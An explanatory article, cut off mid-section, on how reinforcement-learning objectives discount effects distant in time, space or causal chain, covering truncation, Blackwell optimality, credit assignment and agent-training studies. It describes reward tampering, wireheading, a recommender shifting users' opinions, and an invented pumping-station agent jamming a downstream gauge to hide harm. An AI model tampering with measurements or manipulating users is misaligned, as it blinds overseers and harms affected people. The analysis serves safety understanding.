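# How AI objectives weigh consequences that are distant in time or space

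## What does it mean for an objective to weigh effects by distance?

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its training or programming pushes it to increase, such as points in a game, clicks on a page, or a human rater's approval. Most actions have effects well beyond the time and place in which they happen, and few objectives count all these effects equally. Some effects come after scoring has stopped, others get less weight because they come late or happen far away, and many are left out because nobody measures them. This weighting strongly influences how the finished system behaves, including which harms it will cause in exchange for a gain.

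Much of the work on the subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each time step, the agent observes the *state*, or current situation, and picks an *action*. The action leads to a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up the rewards. A game of chess is a natural episode, but a city's traffic lights run continuously, so designers have to choose a cut-off. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020) simulated traffic in hour-long episodes of 720 five-second steps.

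Training tries to increase the *return*, the total reward over time. The textbook form, as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it, is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. Every further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ once more. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. With γ = 1 all rewards count alike, which is fine when episodes end, though in an endless task the sum may grow without limit. Bista illustrates the point of looking ahead with a drone that serves as a flying phone mast and is low on battery: hovering over the crowd earns more now, and leaving to recharge may earn more over the whole mission.

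The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ) steps, is a handy summary of the discount factor γ. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) lists values from 2 steps at γ = 0.5 to about 500 at γ = 0.998. The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. For γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 5%, that is 299 steps.

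Changing the discount factor γ can reverse a decision, sometimes twice. Samiei and colleagues give a small example in which going left pays 10 at once, while going right pays nothing, then 50, then −50. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.2 that is 8, so the agent goes left because the delayed 50 is heavily discounted. At γ = 0.5 it is 12.5, so the agent goes right. At γ = 0.8 it is 8 again, and the agent goes left because the later loss now cancels most of the gain. A moderately longer horizon can therefore make an agent more willing to cause a delayed loss, if it gives enough weight to the benefit but not to the later loss.

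### Delay, distance and causal chains

The discount factor weights effects by delay, but an effect can also be distant in space or in a network of roads, pipes or power lines. Chu and colleagues account for this distance with a *spatial discount factor* α, which multiplies a reward's weight once for every link between the agent and the place where the reward arises. A reward k steps later and d links away then has weight γᵏ × αᵈ. When α = 0, each controller counts only the rewards at its own junction, and when α = 1, it gives every junction in the network equal weight.

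*Causal distance* is the number of intermediate steps, places or agents through which an effect passes. It is easier to see in a drawing than in a formula. A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides. Influencing a circle can be a means to reward only if the circle lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a diamond. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) set out these conventions in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They warn that such a path does not prove that the agent has an incentive to influence the circle.

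*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a content recommender that chooses posts and is rewarded for clicks. Its designers wanted posts that fit the user's interests and had no wish to change the user's opinions. But posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions, so the system may be able to increase its reward by shifting those opinions, for instance with polarising material that makes the user click more predictably.

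The discounted return contains no factor for causal distance. The same harm counts equally whether it passes through ten people or one, provided it arrives at the same time and place. Longer causal chains still tend to lose weight indirectly, because each link usually takes time, so the discount factor γ reduces the weight of the final effect, and because longer chains are more likely to end in effects that the reward does not include.

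In many physical systems the three distances grow together. Chu and colleagues assume that what happens next at one point of a network depends only on that point and its neighbours, so a disturbance has to travel link by link. Effects farther away therefore arrive later and through a longer chain. Samiei and colleagues found something similar when an agent had to walk around a grid and collect 40 rewards. An effective horizon of about 16 steps worked best when the rewards were in tight clusters, rising to about 32 when they were more scattered.

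But an effect can be near by one measure of distance and far by another. Rot under a building's floor is close by but develops slowly. A radio command reaches the other end of the country at once, and a rumour can pass through six people in one office before lunch, which puts its effects many steps from the source but close in time and space. An objective that discounts only delay treats the radio command's effect as immediate, however far away it occurs.

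### Locality of goals

A weighting determines how much an effect counts. A separate question is how far from a system one must look to check whether it has met its goal. In the essay *Locality of goals*, Adam Shimi proposed measuring this distance in a model of the world that includes the system, perhaps a causal graph. The measure is the smallest ball around the system that contains everything needed to check the goal, and a smaller ball means a more local goal. "My sensor reads 23" is about as local as a goal can be. Keeping the room at 23 °C requires a ball the size of the room, and a world without cancer deaths requires one that includes every human being.

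Shimi borrows the thermostat example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked what such a device's goal could be about. Dennett pointed out that the same mechanism, connected to other inputs and outputs, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train without any internal change. Its goal is therefore about the state of its sensor rather than the temperature of the room. If the thermostat also had a camera and a GPS position, and could work out the temperature from all its inputs together, it would detect more of these swaps, and its goal would come to be about this particular room.

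The difference matters for safety because a very local goal can be met by a shortcut. Warming the simple thermostat's sensor with a hand satisfies its goal completely, but the room stays cold. When an AI system manipulates its own input in this way, researchers call it *wireheading*. Goals with a wide reach pose a different problem, because money, equipment and influence help with almost any of them. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted in the comments on *Locality of goals*, puts the thermostat at one end of the scale and the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose goal covers paperclips anywhere in the universe, at the other.

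The ball can also extend through time. Shimi imagines robots that maximise their own twitching over the next second, the next two seconds, and so on up to the whole future. A goal that is short-sighted in this sense can still last forever. "Eat an ice cream within four hours of every moment" never expires, but checking it at any given moment requires looking only four hours in either direction.

One commenter objected that a goal's distance depends on the state of the world. Keeping a room above 23 degrees seems like a local goal, but it stops being one if someone moves the room thousands of miles away or splits it between four galaxies. For almost any goal about the environment, the worst-case distance has no upper limit, so the measure only separates goals about the system itself from goals about anything else. The same commenter noted that a single radius doesn't distinguish how far away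 a thing is from how big it is, so a vase at the far side of the galaxy scores the same as the whole galaxy.

These are good objections to treating locality as a number, but they do less to weaken the rough contrast between sensor and world, on which most of the safety argument rests. Locality also doesn't show how much weight an objective gives to effects at different distances. A controller with α = 0.8 draws reward from its entire network, so the ball has to cover all of it, even though the far end may count for very little.

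### A pumping station on a river

An invented case puts numbers on this. An agent runs a pumping station and can discharge water in a way that gains it 5 now. The discharge will cause a harm of 50 at another station, five links downstream, after 200 steps. Suppose that someone measures this harm and enters it in the agent's reward, and that refusing to discharge is worth 0. On an unweighted count the discharge is a terrible bargain, ten units of harm for each unit of gain. The agent's choice depends on the objective:

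| Objective | Weight on the harm | Harm as counted | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.134 | 6.7 | refuses |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.000035 | 0.002 | accepts |
| γ = 0.99, episode ends after 100 steps | 0 | 0 | accepts |
| γ = 0.99 and α = 0.8 | 0.044 | 2.2 | accepts |

Small changes can reverse the agent's refusal in the first row. At γ = 0.988, the harm counts for about 4.5 and the agent discharges. It also discharges at γ = 0.99 if the harm takes 230 steps to arrive instead of 200. With α = 0.8, the agent still refuses when the victim is one link away, because the harm counts for 5.4, but it discharges when the victim is two links away and the harm counts for 4.3. The people who picked these settings may have had no opinion about the people downstream, since engineers often choose γ, α and the length of an episode to make training run better.

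Discounting a distant harm also differs from excluding it from the objective. With γ = 0.95, the agent would still refuse to discharge if the harm at step 200 exceeded roughly 143,000. If the episode ended after 100 steps, which amounts to *horizon truncation*, the agent would discharge no matter how large that harm was.

### Why a longer reach is not simply better

An objective that ignores distant effects permits distant harm. Raising γ, lengthening the episode and setting α to 1 makes the objective count those effects, but also gives the agent a reason to control the distant future.

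Suppose the agent at the pumping station has one more option. The harm reaches the reward through a gauge at the fifth station, and the agent can jam that gauge in advance, which reduces its return by 1. With γ = 0.95, it has no reason to do so, because discharging is worth 4.998 without jamming the gauge and 4 with it. With γ = 0.99, discharging is worth −1.7, refusing is worth 0, and discharging with a jammed gauge is worth 4. The longer horizon that made the agent refuse before it had this option now gives the agent a reason to tamper with a gauge five stations away, and the harm happens anyway.

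In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use causal influence diagrams to prove a general version of this. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the present step to the end of the episode. Under *myopic training*, which credits each action only with its immediate reward (equivalent to γ = 0), the agent has an incentive to control only the current state and reward. Some researchers use this result to argue for short horizons. However, the result concerns what training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues add that a trained model might still pursue longer-term schemes for reasons that its training did not directly encourage.

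Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, extend the worry from time to space. They discuss "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, or to tasks and situations that training never covered. Survival is useful to a robot fetching a coffee only until the coffee arrives. If a system's goal spans decades and continents, then survival, resources and influence over other agents become useful on the same scale. Their argument is partly a forecast about systems more capable than those of 2022, and such an incentive has little effect until a system can act on it. The agent at the pumping station, for example, would first have to find out that the gauge exists.

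## How do delayed effects drop out of a training signal?

The harm at the pumping station could influence the agent only because somebody measured it and included it in the reward, and even then several ordinary settings removed it from the training signal. Delayed effects can drop out of training in four ways. Training can stop counting rewards before the effect arrives (truncation), or count the effect at a reduced weight (discounting). It can also count the effect in full but fail to learn which action caused it. Finally, the effect can go unmeasured, in which case changing the horizon can't include it.

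Distinguishing these causes matters because a fix for one can be useless or harmful for another. For example, a longer episode fixes truncation, but it doesn't help with an unmeasured harm, and it adds noise to the learning signal.

### Truncation

Truncation is common in *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try out actions itself. Developers often cut the log into segments of a fixed length H because short segments are easier to learn from. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) constructs a small example to show how badly this can fail.

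An agent passes H + 1 decision points in a row. At each one it can act greedily, for a reward of 1, or patiently, for a reward of 0. Any greedy act sets a permanent flag. At the end of the chain, an agent with the flag falls into a trap with a penalty of M, which is larger than H + 1, while an agent without the flag finishes with 0.

A *policy* is a complete rule for which action to take in each state. If H = 9 and M = 1,000, the greedy policy earns 10 over the ten decision points and the patient policy earns 0, so a score that covers only those points makes the greedy policy optimal. Over the full episode, the greedy policy earns 10 − 1,000 = −990, while the patient policy still earns 0. The damage has no upper limit because M can be any size. More data wouldn't help, because the learner is already right about the truncated score.

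Sliding the scoring window forward as the agent moves would not help either. The trap comes within range after a step or two, but by then the agent has set the flag and can no longer avoid the penalty, so acting greedily is its best policy from then on.

Nidadala and Guthi also describe a case in which the training segments leave out the decision that matters. The agent's opening move determines whether it earns 1 or 0 at the end, and everything in between looks the same. If the segments all begin after the opening move and stop before the end, the two moves produce identical data, and no algorithm that works from those segments can tell which was better. They call a problem *H-sufficient* if segments of length H contain enough information to distinguish better policies from worse ones. This condition is hard to check because doing so requires knowing what happens beyond H. Their examples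 are also purpose-built, so they prove that shortening can fail by an arbitrarily large amount but leave open how often real tasks resemble them.

### What lies beyond the time limit

Most training runs have a time limit because frequent resets expose the agent to more varied situations. Whether the limit also excludes later consequences from the objective depends on a detail of the learning algorithm.

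Many algorithms keep an estimate of each state's *value*, the return that the agent can expect from there on. After every step they move the estimate for the state the agent has just left towards a target:

target = r + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

This use of one estimate to correct another is called *bootstrapping*. If the episode has really ended, for example because a robot has fallen over, no further reward follows and the target is r alone. If the episode stopped only because it reached a time limit, the designer can either set the target to r, which ignores any reward that would have come later, or keep the estimated value in the target to account for that reward.

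Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show the difference with a two-state problem. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every step. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to jump at the last step, which leaves no time for the penalties. The agent must know how much time is left to do this; otherwise, its best option is to stay in A. If the task continues, being in B is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 at γ = 0.99. The target for the last-step jump is therefore 1 if training treats the time limit as the end of the task, and 1 − 0.99 × 100 = −98 if training bootstraps from the value of B.

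The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward. With a clock and episodes of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained some distance but would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". With bootstrapping at the time limit, the robot learned from episodes of only 200 steps to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

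According to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), at least one large family of algorithms now bootstraps at time limits but not at true endings as standard practice. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that this brings significant gains on simulated walking tasks, and that developers often overlook the choice or leave it undocumented. Two systems with the same stated episode length can therefore have quite different horizons.

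Bootstrapping accounts for rewards after the time limit only as well as the value estimate predicts them. Suppose the pumping-station agent trains in 100-step episodes that always begin before any discharge. The harm takes 200 steps to arrive, so no episode contains it, and bootstrapping past the limit adds an estimate learned from episodes without the harm. For the estimate to reflect the harm, some episodes would have to start with discharged water already on its way downstream and visible to the agent. The estimated value of those states would then fall, and bootstrapping would carry that reduction back to the moment of discharge. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states for a related reason, namely that short episodes from one fixed start may never reach much of the state space.

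### Discounting

Discounting shrinks delayed effects but keeps them all in the sum, and the best action can switch back and forth as γ rises. In the fork from Samiei and colleagues where a loss follows the gain on the right, the agent switches to the right at γ ≈ 0.28 and back to the left at γ ≈ 0.72. In their second fork, going left still gives an immediate reward of 10, while going right leads to a distant reward worth 200γ⁴ at the moment of choice. The agent therefore switches only once, from left to right at γ ≈ 0.47.

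A single delayed gain makes the best action switch once as the discount factor γ rises, and a gain followed by a loss can make it switch twice. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that the number of switches has no limit. In their construction, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the other starts a fixed series of rewards. The discounted total of that series is a polynomial in γ, and the rewards can be chosen so that it crosses 1 at any list of γ values. In their example, the best action switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. So a designer who finds the same behaviour at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 can't safely conclude that it also occurs at 0.95 or 0.999.

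### Blackwell optimality and average reward

The switching eventually stops if there are finitely many states and actions. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a problem has at least one policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, called a *Blackwell-optimal* policy.

Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. For a fixed policy, the value of any state is one polynomial in γ divided by another. The difference between two policies' values has the same form, so unless it is zero everywhere, it can cross zero only finitely many times. Only policies that always take the same action in the same state need to be compared, and there are finitely many of those. The last crossing must therefore fall somewhere below 1, and no ranking changes after it. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out that, by the same reasoning, the whole range of γ splits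 into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. In the fork with the later loss, going left is Blackwell-optimal and the last crossing is at 0.72.

Once γ is high enough, its exact value stops mattering, but "high enough" can mean very close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews worst cases in which the required effective horizon grows like 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. For 60 states that is on the order of a million steps, and standard methods for solving discounted problems take longer as the effective horizon grows. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that if γ is set even closer to 1 to be safe, a computer's limited precision can blur the small differences between the Blackwell-optimal policy and other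 policies.

Another option is to drop γ and maximise the *average reward* per step over an endless run. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues for this in tasks that never end. A neural network can represent only some policies, and one of these may have a higher discounted value than another from some states but a lower value from others, in which case no single policy is best. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) makes a similar case, objecting that discounted solutions depend on where the agent starts.

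Grand-Clément and Petrik note, however, that the average reward ignores anything the agent gains or loses in a finite time. A harm that recurs forever counts in full, however late it begins, but a single harm of any size adds nothing because it is averaged over an endless run. If the agent at the pumping station discharged only once, neither its gain of 5 nor the harm of 50 would change the average, and neither would a harm of 50 million. In the fork with the later loss, both branches average zero if nothing follows them, so the average doesn't favor either one, while Blackwell optimality favors the one worth 10 over the one worth 0. Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the best possible average reward, but so do many policies that are not Blackwell-optimal.

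Using the average-reward criterion is therefore also a value judgement. It removes the penalty for delay but gives no weight to temporary effects.

### Effects that count but go unlearned

An effect can enter the return at full weight and still leave no mark on behaviour. Training has to work out which of many earlier actions brought it about, which researchers call the *credit assignment problem*. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write down what there is to learn. Take the average reward l steps after the agent picks a certain action in a certain state. Subtract the average reward l steps after that state when the agent acts as it usually does. The difference, χ(l), is the effect of the action at delay l. The action's *advantage* is

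χ(0) + γχ(1) + γ²χ(2) + …

and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. A harm with a long delay appears as a negative χ(l) at some large l.

Rewards are a noisy measure of any one action's effect, because everything else the agent does before and after also affects them. If each step's reward fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 5, the total over 200 steps has a standard deviation of about 71, and an action that immediately gains 5 is hard to pick out. Lowering γ to 0.9 cuts the noise to about 11, so the agent needs about 38 times fewer trials to notice the gain. It also reduces the weight on a harm 200 steps away to less than a billionth. Schulman and colleagues write that γ reduces variance "by downweighting rewards corresponding to delayed effects" but introduces bias. They consider bias the worse problem, since an algorithm with a biased signal can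 settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

The method has a second setting, λ, also between 0 and 1, which controls how much the algorithm relies on observed rewards rather than on its value estimate. A reward that arrives l steps later enters the advantage directly with weight (γλ)ˡ, and the value estimate has to supply the rest. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the harm at the pumping station enters directly with weight 0.000005, although the objective gives it a weight of 0.134. If the value estimate predicts the harm, λ introduces no bias. Otherwise, the harm remains in the objective but has almost no effect on the updates that train the agent.

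When runs are short, designers can keep delayed effects from dropping out of the training signal. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) sets both γ and λ to 1 because its runs take few steps and the only reward comes at the end. In longer tasks, designers often have good reason to use a lower γ, even when they care about the long run.

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate the *evaluation* discount factor, used to judge the finished policy, from the *guidance* discount factor, used by the planning algorithm. A planner that knows the world only from a small sample will find policies that exploit accidents of the sample. A lower guidance factor limits this by leaving fewer policies to choose from. At γ = 0, barring ties, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in every state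 can be optimal. As γ rises, the set of policies that could be optimal in some possible world grows.

The experiments used 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions each, and evaluated every policy at γ = 0.99. The planner learned from 5 to 50 short trajectories. The best guidance discount factor could be below 0.99, and it tended to rise with more data.

The paper also bounds the loss from planning with a shorter horizon. If one plans at γ = 0.9 and judges the result at γ = 0.99, the worst-case bound allows a loss from the shorter horizon alone of up to 90 times the maximum reward per step, in a task where no policy can earn more than 100 times that amount. In the random problems, each action can lead to any of five states, so the effects of a single choice presumably fade within a few steps. The shorter horizon would do much more harm in a task where a long chain of steps ends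 in a trap.

Later work supports the general picture. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for several learning algorithms, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit *regularisation* term, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting noise. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, found that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent can observe only part of its situation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent adjusted a search algorithm's settings while the algorithm ran. Larger discount factors helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable.

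### Three readings of γ

A setting of γ = 0.99 can mean three quite different things, and it looks the same in the code each time.

Designers can use the discount factor, γ, to specify what they want a model to value. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, where they train language models on mathematics problems. They want short reasoning, so they multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning. They prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the policy that earns the most discounted reward, out of a finite set, has the highest success rate and, among policies tied for that rate, the shortest successful reasoning. On a set of grade-school problems, the average response of one model, Qwen2.5 7B, fell from 218 tokens to 170 while its accuracy stayed at 91%.

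Discounting can change which policy scores higher even when the delays are much shorter than the effective horizon. Compare a policy that succeeds 90% of the time with 300 tokens of reasoning and one that succeeds 85% of the time with 100. At γ = 0.9999, the more accurate policy scores higher, 0.87 to 0.84. At γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 tokens, far longer than either answer, yet the briefer policy scores higher, 0.77 to 0.67. Ayoub and colleagues deal with this by lowering γ only as far as training accuracy allows. They can tell when γ is too low because they know what they want it to achieve.

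γ can also be read as the chance that the process survives each step. If a process has a 1% chance of ending at each step, it lasts 100 steps on average, and its expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted return at γ = 0.99. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* builds on this idea by multiplying γ by a further factor below 1 when the agent breaks a safety constraint. The simulation continues, but later rewards count less, as if the process might have ended there. This also reduces the weight of any later harm that the reward includes.

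One can check whether a survival rate is accurate, and also ask what ends when the agent does. If the agent at the pumping station has a 1% chance per step of being switched off, it makes sense to discount its future earnings, because they stop when it is switched off. But the water it has already released will reach the people downstream either way, so the chance of shutdown is no reason to discount the water's effects on them.

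Finally, γ can be used to stabilize learning, as Schulman and colleagues do, even though their stated goal is to maximize the undiscounted total reward. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that γ should ideally come from the task. But training with large neural networks is generally more stable at a lower γ, even when the objective includes no discounting, which makes it less clear what γ represents.

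One way to tell the readings of γ apart is to ask what would justify changing it. If γ expresses a preference, it is a policy decision and should change when people's priorities do. If it is a survival rate, it is an estimate and should change when the measured rate of endings does. If it is a learning device, it is a workaround, set below the evaluation factor only because data and computing power were limited, and it should move towards that factor as they increase.

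Suppose such a team lowers γ at the pumping station from 0.99 to 0.95 because the learning curve looks smoother, and the agent starts to discharge. If the team also evaluates its agents at 0.95, the change looks like an improvement. Without a discount, discharging scores −45 and refusing scores 0. The team would see this gap if it kept Jiang and colleagues' two factors separate, but someone would then have to choose the evaluation factor and defend it. With a single γ, the team makes that choice unknowingly when it tunes for training.

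## What happens when the training horizon is lengthened or shortened?

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents at γ = 0.95 and at γ = 1, using three sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They scored all the agents by the share of tasks completed, with no discount, whereas the pumping-station team judged its agents with the γ used in training.

Ma and colleagues used AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent carries out a user's requests across several apps. The agent has up to 50 turns, and in each one it issues commands and sees the result. At the end, software checks inspect the apps, and the task counts as complete only if every check passes. Ma and colleagues also ran the checks after every turn and based that turn's reward on the change in the share of checks passed. In one of their examples, a user wants an earlier wake-up alarm and no other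 alarms, and there are three checks. An agent that misses one of the other alarms fails the task but still earns two-thirds of the progress reward.

A turn's credit includes the discounted rewards from that turn onward. The table gives completion rates on 168 test tasks, averaged over three training runs. GiGPO, an earlier method, compares turns taken from the same state in different attempts. Ma and colleagues gave it the same progress rewards.

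| Model size (parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 75.3% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% | 57.0% | 74.4% |

Removing the discount helped both methods a lot at the two larger model sizes. At the smallest size, GiGPO gained almost nothing, and ProCredit gained 3 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 2.5 points across its discounted runs. The evidence against discounting is therefore good for the larger models but weak for the smallest.

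GRPO, a simpler method, gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, depending only on whether the attempt succeeded, and applies no discount. It reached 72.8% and 75.0% at the two larger sizes, beating the discounted version of ProCredit. At those sizes, ProCredit's extra information about progress didn't make up for the harm done by the discount.

### The length tax

Ma and colleagues attribute the harm to how discounting treats long attempts. In a successful attempt of T turns, the final outcome contributes γ^(T−t) to the credit of turn t. At γ = 0.95, the last turn gets 1 and a turn 30 turns earlier gets about 0.21. At γ = 1, every turn gets 1.

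Ma and colleagues also prove that if the agent inserts one extra turn that changes nothing in the apps, every earlier turn loses a fraction 1 − γ of the discounted value of the rewards still to come. At γ = 0.95, that is 5% per extra turn. They call this a "length tax". The loss is the same whatever the turn was for, so rereading the list of alarms to make sure none is left lowers that value as much as a pointless query does.

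The tax affects behaviour because training compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 8 turns and another in 16. At γ = 0.95, the first turn gets 0.70 credit for the outcome in the short attempt and 0.46 in the long one, so training favours the short one. Ma and colleagues collected groups of training attempts in which every attempt had succeeded. The shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups, depending on model size. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, the figure fell to 5% to 16%.

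The agents learned to take fewer turns. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model trained with discounting averaged 24.1 turns instead of 31.2, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. Its success rate also fell from 78.7% to 64.8% on medium tasks and from 95.2% to 88.6% on easy tasks. The drop was smallest on easy tasks, presumably because they have fewer necessary steps to skip.

One variant discounted only the groups in which every attempt had succeeded. Training had no failures to correct in these groups, so the discount mainly favoured speed. Discounting these groups alone accounted for nearly half of the loss at 9 billion parameters and about a third at 35 billion, but caused no loss at 4 billion.

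Ayoub and colleagues used the same pressure deliberately, but nobody running the AppWorld experiments wanted shorter attempts. The value of 0.95 was GiGPO's default. Ma and colleagues point out that GiGPO's developers adopted it without testing alternatives.

### Other evidence on discounting in agent training

How severe a discount is depends on the unit of time it applies to. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a text adventure game whose shortest solution takes four steps. With all other settings equal, the model won 78% of its test games with no discount (γ = 1) and 66% at γ = 0.99. The gap of 12 games in 100 is about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

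The discount of γ = 0.99 applied to each token, so its effective horizon was only 100 tokens. In AppWorld, the apparently harsher γ = 0.95 applied to each turn, so its effective horizon was 20 turns of up to 2,048 tokens each.

Ma and colleagues cite Wang and Ammanabrolu's guide to support the broader claim that γ below 1 is incompatible with training that compares groups of attempts. But Wang and Ammanabrolu tested the discount with PPO, which relies on a learned value estimate instead of group comparisons. Their result is a reason to try γ = 1 in multi-turn training, though it isn't direct evidence about group methods.

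Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, recommend keeping the discount. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, and compared four per-turn discount factors. The average score on two problem sets was 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at 0.7, 46.9% at 0.9 and 46.2% at 1.

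This is weak evidence for discounting. Attempts had at most three turns, so even at γ = 0.9 the first turn kept at least 81% of the credit for the outcome. The scores listed for γ = 1 are also identical to those of a run without *reward shaping*, the part of the method that gives partial credit to failed attempts whose code resembles that of successful ones. The comparison between 0.9 and 1 may therefore have changed both discounting and reward shaping. When Ding and colleagues added discounting without reward shaping, the average fell from 46.2% to 45.3%. A mild discount seems to have little effect over three turns, but it could still cause large losses over thirty.

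Differences in episode length also cause problems outside language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, where an agent tunes a search algorithm as it runs, a conventional discount factor consistently reduced performance when episodes differed greatly in length. Setting γ to 1 solved this for DDQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action. With PPO it led to severe variance, although PPO had worked well with γ = 1 in the short text games. Removing the discount brings back the noise that Schulman and colleagues used it to suppress, and how much harm that noise does depends on the combination of task and algorithm.

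### Allowing more turns

Designers can also lengthen the horizon by giving an agent more turns. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's text game, the trained model won 55% of games when it had 6 steps and 88% when it had 16. On software repair tasks, a trained 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3% to 22% when they raised the limit from 10 tool calls to 40. They also doubled the length of text the model could handle, so the extra calls may not account for the whole gain.

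An agent trained with plenty of turns can come to depend on them. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after multi-turn training, counting a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. On programming tasks with a limit of ten turns, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 48.3% to 59.0%. With a quarter of the turns, the model scored 34.0% before training and 29.2% after.

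To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both versions in identical situations and rated their next actions. On the programming tasks, the trained model's action was rated better in only 46.8% of the situations, but in 67.3% of those that followed a deliberately inserted mistake. During training, the reward for whole attempts rose while the average quality of single steps declined. The model had become better at recovering from errors and continuing through long tasks, but not at avoiding errors.

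This is unsurprising given the reward. If only the final outcome counts, the agent isn't penalized for a mistake it repairs before the end. A discount would penalize such mistakes, but as the AppWorld results show, it would also penalize careful checking.

As a different remedy, Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training and gave the agent the number of turns remaining. This raised scores by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the full limit and about 1 point at the full limit, across three training algorithms, two model sizes and four benchmarks. Training with a tight limit forces the agent to choose well early on, and including attempts with a generous limit preserves its long-range skills.

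### Why long horizons are hard to learn

Longer horizons have mostly worked better so far, but Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, found large benefits from shortening the horizon. They trained agents offline, from fixed logs, on four difficult simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes into position (the hardest), two versions of a button puzzle, and a giant maze for a humanoid robot.

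Park and colleagues tested whether more data would be enough. They generated logs of up to a billion *transitions*, or single steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Making the network up to 35 times larger didn't solve the problem. The data-collection method was probably not at fault, because the same algorithms could learn versions of the tasks with fewer objects from logs produced by the same scripts.

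The team then built a much simpler test, a combination lock with a row of 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions is correct and moves the agent one state forward, while the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. γ was 1, so discounting could not explain any failure.

Park and colleagues compared two versions of the same algorithm. The one-step version relies on an estimate of future rewards after every step, while the 64-step version first adds up 64 actual rewards. Both have the same ideal solution, but the one-step version's performance fell faster as the row grew longer.

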